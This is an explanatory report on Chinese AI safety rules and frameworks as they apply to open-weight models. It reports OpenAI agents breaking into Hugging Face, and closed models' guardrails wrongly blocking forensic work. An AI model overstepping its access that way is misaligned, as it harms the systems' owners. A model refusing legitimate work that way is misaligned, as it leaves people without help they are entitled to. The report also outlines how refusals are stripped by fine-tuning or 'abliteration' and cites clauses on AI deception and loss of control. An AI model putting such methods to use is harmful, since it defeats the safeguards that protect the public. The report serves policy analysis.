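# How Chinese safety frameworks and experts treat the risks of open-weight AI models

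## Open weights, and who sets AI safety rules in China

An open-weight AI model is one whose trained parameters, or weights, anyone can download and run. Chinese companies such as DeepSeek, Alibaba and Moonshot AI publish many of the most capable ones. *Beyond DeepSeek*, a Stanford study by Meinhardt, Nong and colleagues (2025), reports that Chinese developers accounted for 17.1% of downloads on Hugging Face, the main public library of such models, between August 2024 and August 2025, against 15.8% for American developers. The Chinese government has encouraged this openness. Since 2023 it has also issued rules, standards and guidance on AI risk, and some of the newer guidance treats open models as a source of risk in themselves. Whether any of these documents limit the publication of weights depends partly on what publication changes technically and partly on which documents companies must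 follow.

### What a download contains

To run a language model, software turns a user's text into numbers, combines them with other numbers called weights in a long series of multiplications, and converts the result into a prediction of the next piece of text. Developers set the weights during training by adjusting them to improve the predictions. The models in Alibaba's Qwen3 family have between 0.6 billion and 235 billion weights, and Moonshot's Kimi K2 has a trillion. At one byte each, a trillion weights take up about a terabyte, which fits on an ordinary hard drive.

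Many researchers reserve "open source" for models whose developers publish the training data and code as well as the weights, which few do. Chinese documents use the word *kaiyuan*, "open source", more loosely, and it normally covers open-weight models.

Most people use a model through a website or an application programming interface (API), which lets other programs send it requests. The model stays on the provider's servers, so the provider can screen each request, close accounts, and change or withdraw the model. In 2026 Anthropic, the American developer of Claude, banned and reported accounts that had used Claude in ways that could support biological weapons work. It could do so in part because Claude runs on a system the company oversees, according to CBS News' *Open-weight AI models are more vulnerable to manipulation and can lack oversight*. When someone runs downloaded weights on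 their own machine, the developer receives no requests to screen and has no account to close.

Someone who has a copy of a model may still lack the hardware to run it well. Graham Webster, a Stanford scholar of Chinese technology policy, notes that small models of around a billion weights work on a phone, but the most capable ones can need millions of dollars' worth of hardware to run at full capacity (Webster (2026), in *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?*).

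### Why a developer cannot undo a release

A developer cannot recall a model's weights once others have copied them. The image generator Stable Diffusion 1.5 is the usual example. Transformer's *The problem with DeepSeek* recounts that, after its release, people discovered it could produce child sexual abuse material. Its distributors eventually withdrew it, but it still circulates widely. Licences offer little help, since those for Alibaba's Qwen3 and DeepSeek's R1 let anyone modify and redistribute the models.

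Open models are also hard to repair. A company can fix a fault in a model on its own servers once, for every user. The publisher of an open model can post a corrected version, but people who prefer the faulty one will keep it. TC260, the national committee that writes China's cybersecurity and AI safety standards, identifies this weakness in its *AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0* (2026), which says that open models' safety mechanisms can be removed, weakened or bypassed and that no update reaches every copy. In the same clause, TC260 also criticizes closed models because their makers set the safety rules alone and outsiders can hardly audit them.

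The filters a provider places around its service are not included when someone downloads the model's weights. DeepSeek acknowledged this in December 2026, when it decided that approval to offer a model through its website or API would not by itself authorise publishing the weights, according to Exame's *IA chinesa pode barrar o download de suas tecnologias mais avançadas* (2026).

Refusals do come with the file, because developers train them into the weights. They typically do this by fine-tuning, which is further training on a comparatively small set of examples, in this case of a model declining harmful requests. Another round of fine-tuning with different examples can teach the model to comply again. A cruder method, which users call abliteration, edits the weights without retraining to suppress the model's tendency to refuse. Users can do either offline, as many times as they like.

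Closed models are not secure either. The *International AI Safety Report* (2025), an international expert assessment chaired by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, reported that sophisticated attackers got past safeguards around half the time when they had ten attempts. But a closed model's provider can see those attempts and respond, while misuse of open models is harder to prevent and trace, according to the report's 2026 edition, as summarised in IISD's *Expert Report Identifies AI Risks, Recommends Solutions* (2026). The 2025 update placed open-weight models less than a year behind the leading closed ones, and Webster says the consensus in Silicon Valley is that the best Chinese models are roughly six months behind. An ability that closed developers guard today may therefore be available in a downloadable model within a year.

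### What release offers in return

The practical attractions of open-weight models are lower cost and local control. A hospital or ministry that runs a model on its own machines keeps its data there and can adapt the model to its work. Meinhardt and colleagues cite a March 2025 count of at least 72 Chinese local government agencies that had built versions of DeepSeek's models into their systems. Users gain privacy only if they run the model locally, and many instead use the developer's app or API.

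Researchers can take an open model apart and reproduce its results. More than 70 companies, including Google, Microsoft and Nvidia, argued in a July 2026 letter that open models let outsiders find and fix vulnerabilities, and that defenders need tools comparable to those of attackers. The signatories have commercial reasons to want open models, but an incident that month supports the claim about defenders. After OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, Hugging Face's security staff tried to analyse the attack with leading closed models, but the models' guardrails misclassified the forensic work as an attack and blocked it. The staff instead ran GLM-5.2, an open model from the Chinese company Z.ai, themselves.

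Yuyuan Tantian, a social media account of China's state broadcaster, argued from the episode in an article that openness gives models a capacity for "self-healing", because institutes, companies and independent developers can find and repair flaws without waiting for one supplier. It appeared in Hong Kong as HK01's *全球下載量破百億 中國AI大模型開源力破西方偏見* (2026). The argument holds for users who want the repairs, but not for users who removed the safeguards on purpose, and TC260's point about updates applies to the copies those users run.

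Chinese developers have their own reasons for releasing model weights. According to Webster, the attention helps start-ups win investors and staff, and the shortage of advanced chips makes it hard for them to serve customers while training the next model. Publishing the weights lets others supply the computing power to serve those customers. A limit on release would therefore hurt a small company more than it would hurt Alibaba, which owns a large cloud business.

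### Flawed copies, misuse and loss of control

Chinese documents on open models often group together risks that differ in who causes the harm and in what might prevent it.

A derivative model is made by fine-tuning or otherwise altering a released model, and it can inherit the original's flaws without anyone intending harm. DeepSeek, for example, made small versions of R1 by training Alibaba's Qwen and Meta's Llama models to imitate it, so a defect in one of these versions might come from R1 or from the Qwen or Llama model it was built on. In September 2025, derivatives of Chinese models made up 63% of all new derivatives on Hugging Face. Better testing before release helps, as does releasing a corrected version, because honest companies and public bodies that run services on a model want one.

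Misuse involves a person who intends the harm, such as a criminal who removes a model's refusals and uses it to write attack software. Releasing a corrected version does not stop someone who chooses not to install it. Webster argues that the user's skills and resources matter as much as the model, so a more capable release does not automatically create a more dangerous attacker. Still, withholding the weights affects this risk more directly than it affects the others.

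Loss of control means that an AI system acts against its operators' intentions and they cannot reliably correct or stop it. This does not require open weights, since the agents that broke into Hugging Face ran on closed OpenAI models. Releasing the weights changes the response, because a company can shut down a model that exists only on its own servers, while every operator of a downloaded copy has to notice the problem and act separately.

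Warnings about "open-source risk" may therefore imply quite different remedies. Better testing for inherited defects, for example, would not restrict the freedom to publish. The vocabulary can also be confusing. TC260 sorts AI risks into those inherent in the technology, those that arise in use, and *yansheng* risks, which cover effects on society, up to and including AI escaping human control. The English table of contents of its 2026 framework translates *yansheng* as "secondary" in one chapter and "derivative" in another. Neither term refers to derivative models.

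### One word for safety and security

Mandarin generally uses one word, *anquan* (安全), for both safety and security. It appears in the title of the AI Safety Governance Framework and in the name of the body that wrote it, the National Technical Committee 260 on Cybersecurity. When Chinese companies and institutes published a set of AI commitments in July 2025, *anquan* became "Security and Safety" in the official English title (ITHome, *《中国人工智能安全承诺框架》发布*, 2025).

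The 2026 framework lists under *anquan* invented answers, poisoned training data, models that deceive their testers, and the danger that foreign export controls will cut off China's supply of chips. Sheehan and Singer (2025) judge, in *How China Views AI Risks and What to do About Them*, an analysis for the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, that control of politically sensitive content has been the core driver of China's binding AI rules so far. An official who calls for or promises stronger AI *anquan* may have any of these in mind, so such statements are weak evidence of concern about downloadable weights.

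Official texts also pair *anquan* with development. China's generative AI regulation commits the state to "equal emphasis on development and security". In 2014, Xi Jinping called development the foundation of security and security a precondition of development. The 2026 framework repeats the commitment to equal emphasis but, in the same sentence, makes promoting AI innovation the first priority. Webster reads the pairing as a tension that Beijing has not yet resolved. Sheehan and Singer judged in October 2025 that the government gave development more weight in both rhetoric and practice. The formula gives no way to determine when a model becomes too dangerous to publish.

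### The institutions

The Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC) is the country's most powerful regulator of the internet, data and AI. It runs the filing procedure (*bei'an*) that generative AI services must pass before opening to the Chinese public. It also guides TC260. Research bodies and companies contributed to TC260's 2026 framework, among them the Chinese Academy of Cyberspace Studies and a CAC technical centre, according to Xinhua's *《人工智能安全治理框架3.0》发布* (2026). Companies also help write other guidance. Alibaba Cloud, Huawei, Xiaomi and Ant Group worked on a draft guide to the safe use of AI that TC260 circulated in January 2026.

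The Ministry of Commerce (MOFCOM) regulates technology exports. Since 2001 it has added to a catalogue of technologies that the state bans from export or allows to be exported only under licence. In October 2026 it proposed extending the catalogue to parts of the AI industry, as ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (2026) describes.

The National Development and Reform Commission (NDRC), the state's economic planner, deals with AI mainly as a matter of growth and investment, but it also helps issue safety policy. In May 2026 it issued a policy with the CAC and the industry ministry on AI agents, which are systems that carry out multi-step tasks with some independence. The policy identified "operational loss of control" as a risk, according to The Standard's *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control* (2026).

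The China Academy of Information and Communications Technology (CAICT) is a research institute under the industry ministry and has no power to regulate. It writes studies and guidance for companies, such as *人工智能安全治理研究报告* (2026), a report on how firms should organise AI safety. It is also the secretariat of the AI Industry Alliance, the industry body behind the company safety commitments of December 2024, and CAICT's president is the alliance's secretary-general. Because a state institute is so closely involved, an industry pledge in China carries more weight than its legal status would suggest.

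### Which documents bind

In descending order of force, the instruments are these:

| Instrument | Who issues it | Effect on a company | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Law | National People's Congress or its Standing Committee | Binding; prevails over everything below | Cybersecurity Law |
| Departmental rule | Ministries or the CAC, often jointly | Binding within its scope; limited penalties of its own | Generative AI measures of 2023 |
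| National standard | State standards authorities; TC260 drafts those in its field | Binding if mandatory; if only recommended, voluntary until a regulator or contract relies on it | Mandatory standard on AI agent safety, in drafting in 2026 |
| Technical document | TC260 and similar bodies | Guidance only | AI Safety Governance Framework |
| Company pledge | The signatories | Reputation only | AI Industry Alliance commitments |

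Some documents rank between the rows of the table. The State Council, China's cabinet, issues administrative regulations that rank just below laws, and MOFCOM's export catalogue takes its legal force from one of these. Joint policies, such as the one on agents, rank below departmental rules. Officials use them to steer companies, but the policies cannot create new penalties.

Ideas in non-binding documents can also move into firmer ones. TC260 describes its practice guides as technical documents that offer guidance on standards, in the preface to its *网络安全标准实践指南* (2026), and its framework is no more binding than they are. Sheehan and Singer compare the framework with the voluntary AI risk guidance from NIST, the American standards agency, but expect China to turn its version into binding standards much faster. Ten days after the 2025 edition appeared, TC260 was already inviting organisations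 to help draft a formal standard on grading AI risks, one of that edition's new ideas. A sentence about open models in the framework can therefore be read as an early draft of something firmer, though the firmer text may never follow.

The government does not need a published rule to stop a release. Webster is certain that Beijing could prevent a company from publishing weights, by legal or other means. Since DeepSeek V4, GLM-5.2 and Kimi K3 all came out, he concludes that officials did not see their open distribution as an unacceptable risk. However, the models could also have come out if no official had examined the question closely. In December 2025, Meinhardt and colleagues saw no sign of an imminent policy shift, but thought that a serious AI accident or a threat to national security could lead the government to restrict open models quickly. They cite the crackdown on Chinese technology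 platforms that began in late 2020 as evidence that the government is always weighing rapid innovation against its need to control private technology companies.

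## From 2023: the duties of companies that build services on open models

China's first binding rules for generative AI apply to companies that offer a model's output to the Chinese public, whether or not they trained the model. The rules set no conditions for developers who only post weights for others to download.

### Who counts as a provider

The CAC and six other agencies issued the Interim Measures for the Management of Generative AI Services in July 2023, and they took effect on 15 August. Article 2 applies the rules to anyone who uses generative AI to provide text, images, audio, video or other content to the public in mainland China. It exempts companies, universities, research institutes and other bodies that develop or use the technology without offering it to the public there. An official question-and-answer note on the measures repeats the exemption and promises "inclusive and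 prudent" regulation.

The agencies had narrowed the scope during drafting. Their April 2023 draft applied to those who "research, develop or use" generative AI products to serve the public. The final text keeps only use, as a comparison by the law firm Han Kun (2023) shows. Posting model weights therefore seems to fall outside the measures, because a download gives the public no generated content. This is an inference, since Article 2 mentions neither weights nor open source.

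The agencies also relaxed the security assessment requirement. The draft required every provider to apply to the CAC for an assessment before opening a service, according to the Library of Congress (2023). Article 17 of the final measures requires this only of services "with public opinion attributes or social mobilization capabilities". In *一文浅析用户部署或使用DeepSeek等大模型AI需要注意的法律问题*, a law firm's guide for users of DeepSeek, 李 and 徐 cite an older official definition of this phrase that includes chat groups, public accounts, information sharing and mini-programs. A company that opens a chatbot to everyone therefore cannot safely assume it is exempt.

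Under Article 9 of the *Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services*, in AGORA's English version, a provider is responsible as a producer of online content for what its chatbot writes, even if another company trained the model. That content must also reflect "core socialist values", a requirement Bit Wise highlights in *SB 1047 with Socialist Characteristics*. Article 22 also counts a company that offers a model through an API as a provider, so if a developer sells API access and a customer builds a public app on it, both may have duties. If the customer downloads the weights instead, only the customer provides the service.

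The older deep synthesis provisions, in force since January 2023, make the position of developers less certain. They cover software that generates or alters text, voices, images and video. According to *中国人工智能监管法规全景解析* (解, 任 and 周, 2026), the provisions require both providers and "technical supporters" to file their algorithms if the service can influence public opinion. A developer that maintains a model for a particular customer could plausibly be a technical supporter, but the term seems harder to apply to a developer whose weights a stranger has downloaded.

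### Filing and registration

Two procedures apply to public generative AI services. A company whose service runs on its own model goes through filing, which ends with a review by the national CAC. A company whose app directly calls a model that has already passed filing goes through registration (*dengji*) with the local cyberspace office. The main difference in the paperwork, as Guangzhou's official guide shows, is that a company that registers does not have to submit a safety assessment report.

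Registrations are growing faster than filings. By the end of 2025 the authorities had filed 748 services and registered 435 apps or functions, according to MLex's *China's generative AI registry expands as filings, registrations surge in 2025* (2026). The totals had reached 1,245 and 955 by 31 October 2026, according to a notice from the CAC, 国家网信办's *关于发布生成式人工智能服务已备案信息的公告（2026年9月至10月）* (2026). Registrations more than doubled in those ten months, which suggests that a growing share of Chinese AI products relies on a model someone else has already filed.

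Under the CAC's notice, registration is the route for apps that call a filed model "through an API or other means". Running an unaltered copy of a filed open model on a company's own server might count as "other means", but the CAC does not define the phrase.

*企业AI备案了吗？*, a 2026 legal guide on the website Mondaq, advises that a company will normally have to file if it puts an unfiled open model on its own servers and offers it to the public under its own name. Writing prompts for a filed model, or connecting it to a database of company documents, usually does not change its filing status. Substantial fine-tuning may, but regulators have published no threshold. The guide suggests looking at whether the weights changed, whether the model's abilities changed materially, and who controls the model and is responsible for its output.

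### The clause on filed models

For a time, TC260 went further and restricted which models providers could build on. TC260's *Basic security requirements for generative artificial intelligence service* (2024), a technical document published that February, set out the safety assessment that companies attach to a filing. Clause 6(a) required any provider using a third party's foundation model to choose one that had been filed with the authorities. Read strictly, this barred providers from building a public service on Meta's Llama, however well they had tested it, unless someone had filed that model first.

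The clause was weaker than its wording because a provider that had not met a requirement could report this, explain why, and either show that other measures achieved the same effect or submit a plan for meeting it later. The provider could also carry out the whole assessment itself, though its legal representative and the managers responsible for safety and legality had to sign the report.

The clause does not appear in the national standard that followed, the State Administration for Market Regulation's *Cybersecurity Technology* (2025), numbered GB/T 45654-2025. The standard took effect on 1 November 2025, and DeepSeek and Alibaba Cloud helped draft it. A company may now build on an unfiled open model without breaching the standard, but it still cannot use the lighter registration route, which requires a filed model. The "T" in the number marks the standard as recommended, but TC260 wrote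 it to support filing, so a company that ignored it would probably struggle to pass the review.

GB/T 45654-2025 also omits the 2024 document's instruction that providers watch for AI that could deceive people, copy itself or modify itself, and for the use of AI to write malware or make biological or chemical weapons. Both documents list the same 31 risks to test for, in five groups: violations of core socialist values, discrimination, commercial wrongdoing, infringement of other people's rights, and unreliable answers in sensitive fields such as medicine. The list does not mention malware or weapons. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University that translated the 2024 document, noted that some of the risks it covers are recognised internationally while others, such as how to answer questions about China's political system, are specific to the censored Chinese internet.

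The standard adds requirements that matter to users of open models. Providers must regularly check for backdoors, which are hidden behaviours that a particular input triggers, and deal with any they find. If a model runs on the user's own device, the provider must activate it through an official channel, filter its output on the device, update the filter when the device is online, and send security patches. These rules come closest to addressing models that run outside their maker's servers, but they depend on the provider keeping a connection to each device.

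### An example: a fine-tuned chatbot

Suppose a company in Guangzhou downloads an open-weight model, fine-tunes it on its own customer conversations and opens a chatbot to the Chinese public. Because it has changed the weights and controls the resulting model, it should plan for filing rather than registration. It would go through roughly these steps.

1. **Check the training data.** The company samples each data source before and after collecting from it, and rejects the source if more than 5% of the content is illegal or harmful. It filters everything before training and obtains consent for personal information. The standard's appendix suggests that people review at least 4,000 items, with 96% passing, and that software screen at least a tenth of the data, with 98% passing. A companion standard, GB/T 45652-2025, has a separate chapter on fine-tuning data.

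2. **Test the answers.** The company assembles at least 2,000 test questions covering all 31 risks. It then draws 1,000 for human graders and 1,000 for automated ones, and at least 90% of the answers must be free of the listed risks. The pass rate applies to what the model produces before any filter changes it.

3. **Test the refusals.** The model should refuse at least 95% of a sample of questions it ought to refuse, and no more than 5% of a sample it ought to answer. The questions it ought to answer include ones about China's political system, history and ethnic groups, so the company cannot pass by training the model to avoid those subjects altogether.

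4. **File the service.** The company asks the provincial cyberspace office for the form. It returns this with the safety assessment, the user agreement, the privacy policy, the rules its data labellers followed, its list of blocked keywords and its test questions. It also supplies two test accounts, one with its extra content filters and one without. The provincial office reviews the papers and tests the model, and the national CAC then does its own review. A company that fails must correct the papers or adjust the model and apply again.

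5. **File the algorithm.** This is a separate procedure under the 2022 rules on recommendation algorithms. The company registers itself, then describes how the algorithm works and submits a self-assessment. The rules allow ten working days from the start of the service.

6. **Label the output.** Since September 2025, providers have had to add visible labels, such as a notice that AI generated the content, and hidden ones in the file's metadata. The labelling method comes from GB 45438-2025, which, unlike the two standards above, is mandatory. The company must also display its model's name and filing number prominently.

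7. **Keep watch and keep records.** The company monitors what users type, suspends those who repeatedly enter illegal or harmful material, employs staff to supervise the service and handles complaints. It keeps records of its data sources, backdoor checks and user permissions, and it repeats the assessment after any major update. A TC260 guide of September 2025 also asks providers to report serious incidents immediately, as Mondaq's *2025年中国人工智能治理的关键进展* explains. One example is a serious breach of core socialist values that affects more than 10,000 users.

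The testing in steps 2 to 4 is relevant to open weights because regulators can see how the model behaves without the provider's extra filters, which is closer to what someone who downloads it would get. But regulators mainly look for prohibited content, and they test the model with its trained refusals in place. A pass is therefore weak evidence of how the model would behave after someone removed those refusals.

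The data requirements are poorly suited to a company that builds on a downloaded model. The standard's definition of training data includes the data used in pre-training, the first stage, in which a model learns language from huge amounts of text. The company can check its own fine-tuning data, but it usually cannot see the data the original developer used. The standard has no separate rules for providers in this position.

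If the company instead uploaded its fine-tuned model to Hugging Face and opened no service, nothing in the Interim Measures would require it to take these steps. A developer such as Alibaba, which both publishes weights and runs public services in China, has to test the model for its services and may well publish a version that has passed. That duty comes from running the services, so a laboratory that only publishes weights has no equivalent duty.

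### Staff tools and foreign customers

If the company gave the same chatbot only to its employees, the Interim Measures would not apply, and the chatbot would need neither filing nor registration. Data protection law would still govern any personal information that staff entered, according to the Mondaq guide. Opening the chatbot to customers in mainland China would end the exemption.

The Interim Measures also do not cover services sold only abroad. "Abroad" includes Hong Kong, Macao and Taiwan, because the Chinese term for the covered territory refers to the mainland. A company selling such a service would have to comply with local law in each market, and China's export rules could apply if MOFCOM extends them as it proposed in October 2026. The measures therefore do not protect overseas users of Chinese open models, who account for a large share of the downloads.

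### Running DeepSeek in-house

After DeepSeek released R1 in January 2025, Chinese organisations rushed to install its models. 李 and 徐 mention government service systems in Guangdong and Jiangsu, the three large state telecoms companies, and universities such as Zhejiang, which built an assistant on DeepSeek's V3 model. Many of these tools served only staff or students, so they did not need filing. Organisations with little experience of running AI became responsible for servers, passwords and updates that a commercial provider would have handled.

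In March 2025 China's national cybersecurity notification centre warned about Ollama, a free program that many people use to run downloaded models. The centre said that the program's default settings let outsiders reach a model without permission, and that most organisations running it privately had not changed them. It said this could lead to leaked data, stolen computing power and interrupted services, and advised users to restrict outside access. The danger came from careless installation, so it would have existed even with a safe model, and limits on the release of weights would not have solved it.

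TC260 took a similar approach in January 2026, when it circulated a draft guide to the safe use of AI for comment. The guide is advisory, but it applies to organisations in every industry and so reaches the internal tools that the Interim Measures leave out. It has several requests for those who use open models:

- Organisations that adapt open-source resources should follow the licences, audit the code and frameworks they use, and fix any vulnerabilities.
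- Before deployment they should check software and outside tools for known flaws, and guard against backdoors planted by suppliers.
- Those using their own servers should install firewalls and intrusion detection and control who has access.
- Each organisation should name a person with primary responsibility for safety and record why it chose a particular model, data source and method of deployment.

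The draft also asks organisations to grade each use of AI on a five-level risk scale, using TC260's 2025 framework to identify the risks. The companies that build and run the system should have a safety capability at least equal to that grade. They should plan for human takeover, restoring an earlier version and emergency shutdown, and should repeat their safety tests every year. When they retire a system, they should destroy their copy of the weights so that nobody can load it again.

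### What officials enforce

Officials enforce the filing rules. The Mondaq guide describes a company that added a chatbot to its product through the API of a filed model and assumed that the developer's filing was enough. The local cyberspace office required the company to complete the proper procedure. In 2025 the CAC targeted unfiled models in the first phase of a national campaign against AI misuse. By June, according to Mondaq's review of the year, Shanghai platforms working under the city's cyberspace office had taken down more than 2,700 AI agents that broke the rules.

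The CAC began another campaign in April 2026 and again listed failure to file or register among its first priorities. In the first phase, officials acted against more than 14,000 websites, apps, agents and other AI products. That total covers every kind of violation, so it does not show how many had skipped filing. It includes only products offered to users, not models posted for download.

Compliance with the detailed safety requirements is harder to judge. Officials can easily see whether an app displays a filing number, but to find out whether its provider looked for backdoors, they would have to examine the provider's records or the model itself. CSET, which also translated the 2025 standard, doubted how far the authorities could enforce the standard's stricter measures, given the fierce competition and rapid model releases in China's AI industry.

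Responsibility is least clear when a fault in an open model reaches the public through a derivative. If the Guangzhou company's chatbot gave dangerous medical advice because of a flaw in the original weights, the company would be responsible as the provider. The Interim Measures would not require the original developer to fix the flaw or warn others who had built on the same model. Those others would be hard to find, because the 2025 standard only recommends that providers disclose which foundation model they used, and the filing number on a chatbot identifies the company that runs it.

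TC260's draft guide divides responsibility among those who supply data, build or adapt a system, operate it and use it, but it has no separate role for a developer that publishes a model and takes no further part. The draft acknowledges that it is hard to establish who is responsible when AI causes harm. For uses that could endanger people's lives or health, it encourages companies to arrange humanitarian aid in advance, so that victims of a major accident receive help before anyone has settled who was at fault. Legal scholars have proposed several ways to divide responsibility between developers and deployers, but neither the Interim Measures nor the 2025 standard adopts one.

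## The 2024 framework and its 2025 revision: what each says about open models

TC260 published the first edition of its AI Safety Governance Framework on 9 September 2024 and the second on 15 September 2025. Both contain guidelines for developers, whom the Interim Measures do not cover unless they also offer a service to the public. The framework is therefore a natural place for TC260 to suggest conditions for publishing weights, though these would not be binding.

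In 2024 TC260 recommended open source as a way to reduce China's dependence on foreign technology. Its main concern about reused models was that a flaw in one would spread to others built on it. In 2025 it also warned that open models help criminals, but called for better assessment rather than a limit on release.

### Drafters and structure

TC260 wrote the first edition to carry out the Global AI Governance Initiative, which Xi Jinping announced in October 2023. Geopolitechs' *China Releases Upgraded AI Safety Governance Framework to Tackle Emerging AI Risks* says TC260 gathered views from across the AI community and aimed for a text that companies would accept. The analysis also translates the CAC's announcement of the second edition. China's national computer emergency response centre, CNCERT/CC, organised the drafting of that edition under the CAC's guidance, with AI institutes and companies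 taking part. Sheehan and Singer found Alibaba and Huawei in the acknowledgements, so the warnings about open models come partly from a company, Alibaba, that releases them.

The announcement describes the second edition as a technical document of TC260. In *AI Guideline for Global Collaboration, Risk Management*, an article for the state-run *Science and Technology Daily*, Lin (2025) says the Chinese government drafted it. Lin's looser description suggests how much official backing readers in China may see in the non-binding text.

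The first edition lists 26 risks in two groups. Inherent risks come from models, training data and computing systems. Application risks arise when people use AI, and TC260 divides them into risks in cyberspace, in the physical world, to people's beliefs ("cognitive" risks) and to ethics. The framework then sets out technical and governance measures and gives guidelines for developers, service providers, users in key sectors such as government, and the general public. A table at the end matches each risk to measures.

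The second edition keeps most of this structure, according to *TC260 Published AI Safety Governance Framework 2.0*, a summary by SESEC, a European project that follows Chinese standards. TC260 added a third group of risks, the *yansheng* risks to society as a whole, such as job losses and pressure on energy supplies. It also added a method of grading risk and reorganised the guidelines by stage of a system's life instead of by audience. Jiang's *Framework seeks to keep AI in line* (2025) describes the change as a shift from a static list of risks to a method that covers the full life cycle.

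Geopolitechs also attributes all three groups to the 2024 edition, but that edition has only two. TC260 did mention employment and uncontrollable AI there, but under ethical risks.

### The 2024 edition: open source as a remedy

The English text of TC260's *AI Safety Governance Framework (Version 1.0)* (2024) uses the term "open-source" once, in a recommendation on supply chains. Clause 5.5 recommends making "AI technologies available to the public under open-source terms" and jointly developing chips, frameworks and software. This is a response to the risk, described in clause 3.1.3(c), that certain countries will use export restrictions to cut off supplies of chips, software and tools.

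Open-weight models suit that purpose, because the permanence that makes them hard to control also makes them a dependable supply.

Clause 3.2.1(e), on "security flaw transmission caused by model reuse", bears most directly on the risks of open models. In it, TC260 says that companies commonly fine-tune or re-engineer foundation models, the general-purpose models on which others build, and that a flaw in the original will pass to the models downstream. TC260 attributes the problem to reuse rather than publication, and the clause does not distinguish between a downloaded model and a closed one that customers may fine-tune on the provider's servers.

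The closing table offers little help with inherited flaws. It matches model reuse to clauses 4.2.1(a) and (b), which recommend protecting a model from tampering while it runs and preventing systems from mishandling sensitive data in their output. A company could do both and still miss a backdoor already in the model when it arrived. The table contains other careless matches, so it is a poor guide to what TC260 intended. It matches accidents in finance, energy and transport to a measure for tracing weapons manufacture, and poisoned training data to a clause on export controls.

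Clause 6.2(e), in the guidelines for service providers, is more useful. TC260 asks providers to review developers' responsibility statements so that "the chain of responsibility can be traced back to any recursively employed AI models". If the Guangzhou company in the earlier example had built its chatbot on someone else's fine-tuned version of Qwen, it would have to review the statements for both the fine-tuned version and Qwen itself. But the clause works only if developers issue such statements. The permissive licences common among open models disclaim liability instead, and an anonymous uploader may have issued nothing.

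TC260 also left models out of its advice on suppliers. In clause 4.1.3(d), it asks companies to consider the security of their chips, software, tools, computing infrastructure and data sources, and to track and repair flaws in software and hardware. A downloaded model is also a supplied component, and for many Chinese companies it is the most important one.

### Misuse in the 2024 edition

In its 2024 framework, TC260 warned that AI makes cyberattacks easier to launch, for example by finding vulnerabilities or writing malicious code (clause 3.2.1(d)). It also warned that AI could greatly reduce the skill non-experts need to make and use nuclear, biological and chemical weapons and missiles (clause 3.2.2(c)). TC260 attributed these dangers to "improper use or abuse" of AI in general and did not connect them to the publication of weights.

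Most of the measures it proposed would work only where a provider controls users' access to the model, and a developer that only publishes weights has no service to limit or end. Clause 4.2.2(a) recommends limiting a service according to what the user needs it for and removing features that people might abuse. Clause 4.2.2(b) recommends tracing the end use of AI systems to keep them out of weapons manufacture. Under clause 6.2(i), providers should reserve the right in their contracts to end a service early if they detect misuse.

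In clause 4.1.2(c), TC260 recommends excluding sensitive data on nuclear, biological and chemical weapons and missiles from training, a measure that would still offer some protection after a model is downloaded. Removing a model's refusals doesn't restore information left out of its training, so excluding the data protects better than training the model to refuse. But someone who already has the missing material can fine-tune the model on it. In the closing table, TC260 matches this clause to the risks of data leaks and harmful training content, and not to weapons misuse.

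The 2024 text also covers loss of control. Clause 3.2.4(c) describes a future risk that AI will acquire outside resources, copy itself, become self-aware and try to seize control from humans. The matching measure, clause 4.2.4(b), recommends emergency controls for AI used in government, critical infrastructure and areas that affect public health and safety. This measure does not cover a private person running a downloaded model at home.

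In clause 3.1.1(d), TC260 listed the theft and modification of a model's "parameters", or weights, as a risk to intellectual property and business secrets. That makes sense for a company selling access to a closed model. But theft is not a meaningful risk for a developer that publishes its weights, and modification is one of the purposes of release.

### Clauses of 2024 that could have limited release

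Clause 5.1 of the 2024 edition recommends registering AI systems whose "computing and reasoning capacities have reached a certain threshold", along with systems in particular industries, and requiring them to have safety protection throughout their life cycle. If ministries turned this recommendation into rules, it could affect whether a developer may publish a model, because a regulator could use the register to examine the most capable models before release.

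But TC260 gave no threshold and did not say whether registration should come before publication or who could refuse registration. It also referred to systems, which usually means a model together with the software around it, so weights alone might not count. It would be hard to require a developer to provide safety protection throughout a system's life when the model runs on other people's machines. China's filing rules have not followed the proposal, since they depend on whether a service is open to the public, not on how much computing power went into its model.

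The other candidate is clause 4.1.2(f), under which providing models and algorithms abroad "should comply with export control requirements". Posting weights on an American website could plausibly count as providing them abroad. The clause adds no restriction of its own, so its effect depends on what MOFCOM lists in its export catalogue.

Under the guidelines in clause 6.1, developers should test safety regularly, set clear rules and methods for the tests, run simulations in an isolated environment, and write reports with plans for improvement. They should also judge whether a product is ready based on the legal and risk requirements of its target markets. TC260 did not say what a developer should do with a model that performs badly, so a company could publish the weights with a list of known faults and still follow the guidelines as written.

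### What TC260 added in 2025

Sheehan and Singer consider the 2025 edition the first authoritative Chinese discussion of risks from open-weight models. TC260's 2024 text is consistent with that claim, since it discusses model reuse but does not mention open release. Between the two editions, Chinese companies released many more open models, and small ones in particular made AI easier for anyone to adopt.

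TC260 now described two dangers. The first was the old problem of inherited flaws on a larger scale, since a defect in an open base model can spread and grow as thousands of people fine-tune and deploy it. The second, which was new, was that open-source foundation models make it "easier for criminals to train 'malicious models'". A criminal who wants a model for scam messages or attack software can adapt a capable open one instead of paying to train one from scratch.

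The response to both dangers was a single sentence recommending stronger assessment of "security flaws propagation from foundation models and open-source models". Sheehan and Singer call this unsatisfying, and it addresses inherited flaws much better than malicious models. Testing a base model for backdoors and weaknesses would do little about malicious models, because those flaws are not what makes them dangerous. An assessment of that risk would have to measure how dangerous a model becomes once its refusals are removed, and someone would then have to decide how bad a result would justify keeping the weights private.

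The sentence also doesn't specify who should do the assessment. The original developer knows the model best, a site such as Hugging Face could check every upload, and the company that deploys the model knows how it will be used. The rule would differ depending on which of them was responsible, and only the developer or the hosting site could assess the model before publication.

The new guidelines do not settle the matter either. Geopolitechs counts more than 30 measures across the four stages of research and development, deployment, operation and use. They include the ability to return to an earlier version, checks on third-party tools for vulnerabilities, logging, and watermarking, which hides a mark in AI output so that others can identify it. A company that builds and runs a system can carry out all four stages itself, but once a developer releases a model openly, others are responsible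 for every stage after research and development.

### Weapons knowledge and retrieval

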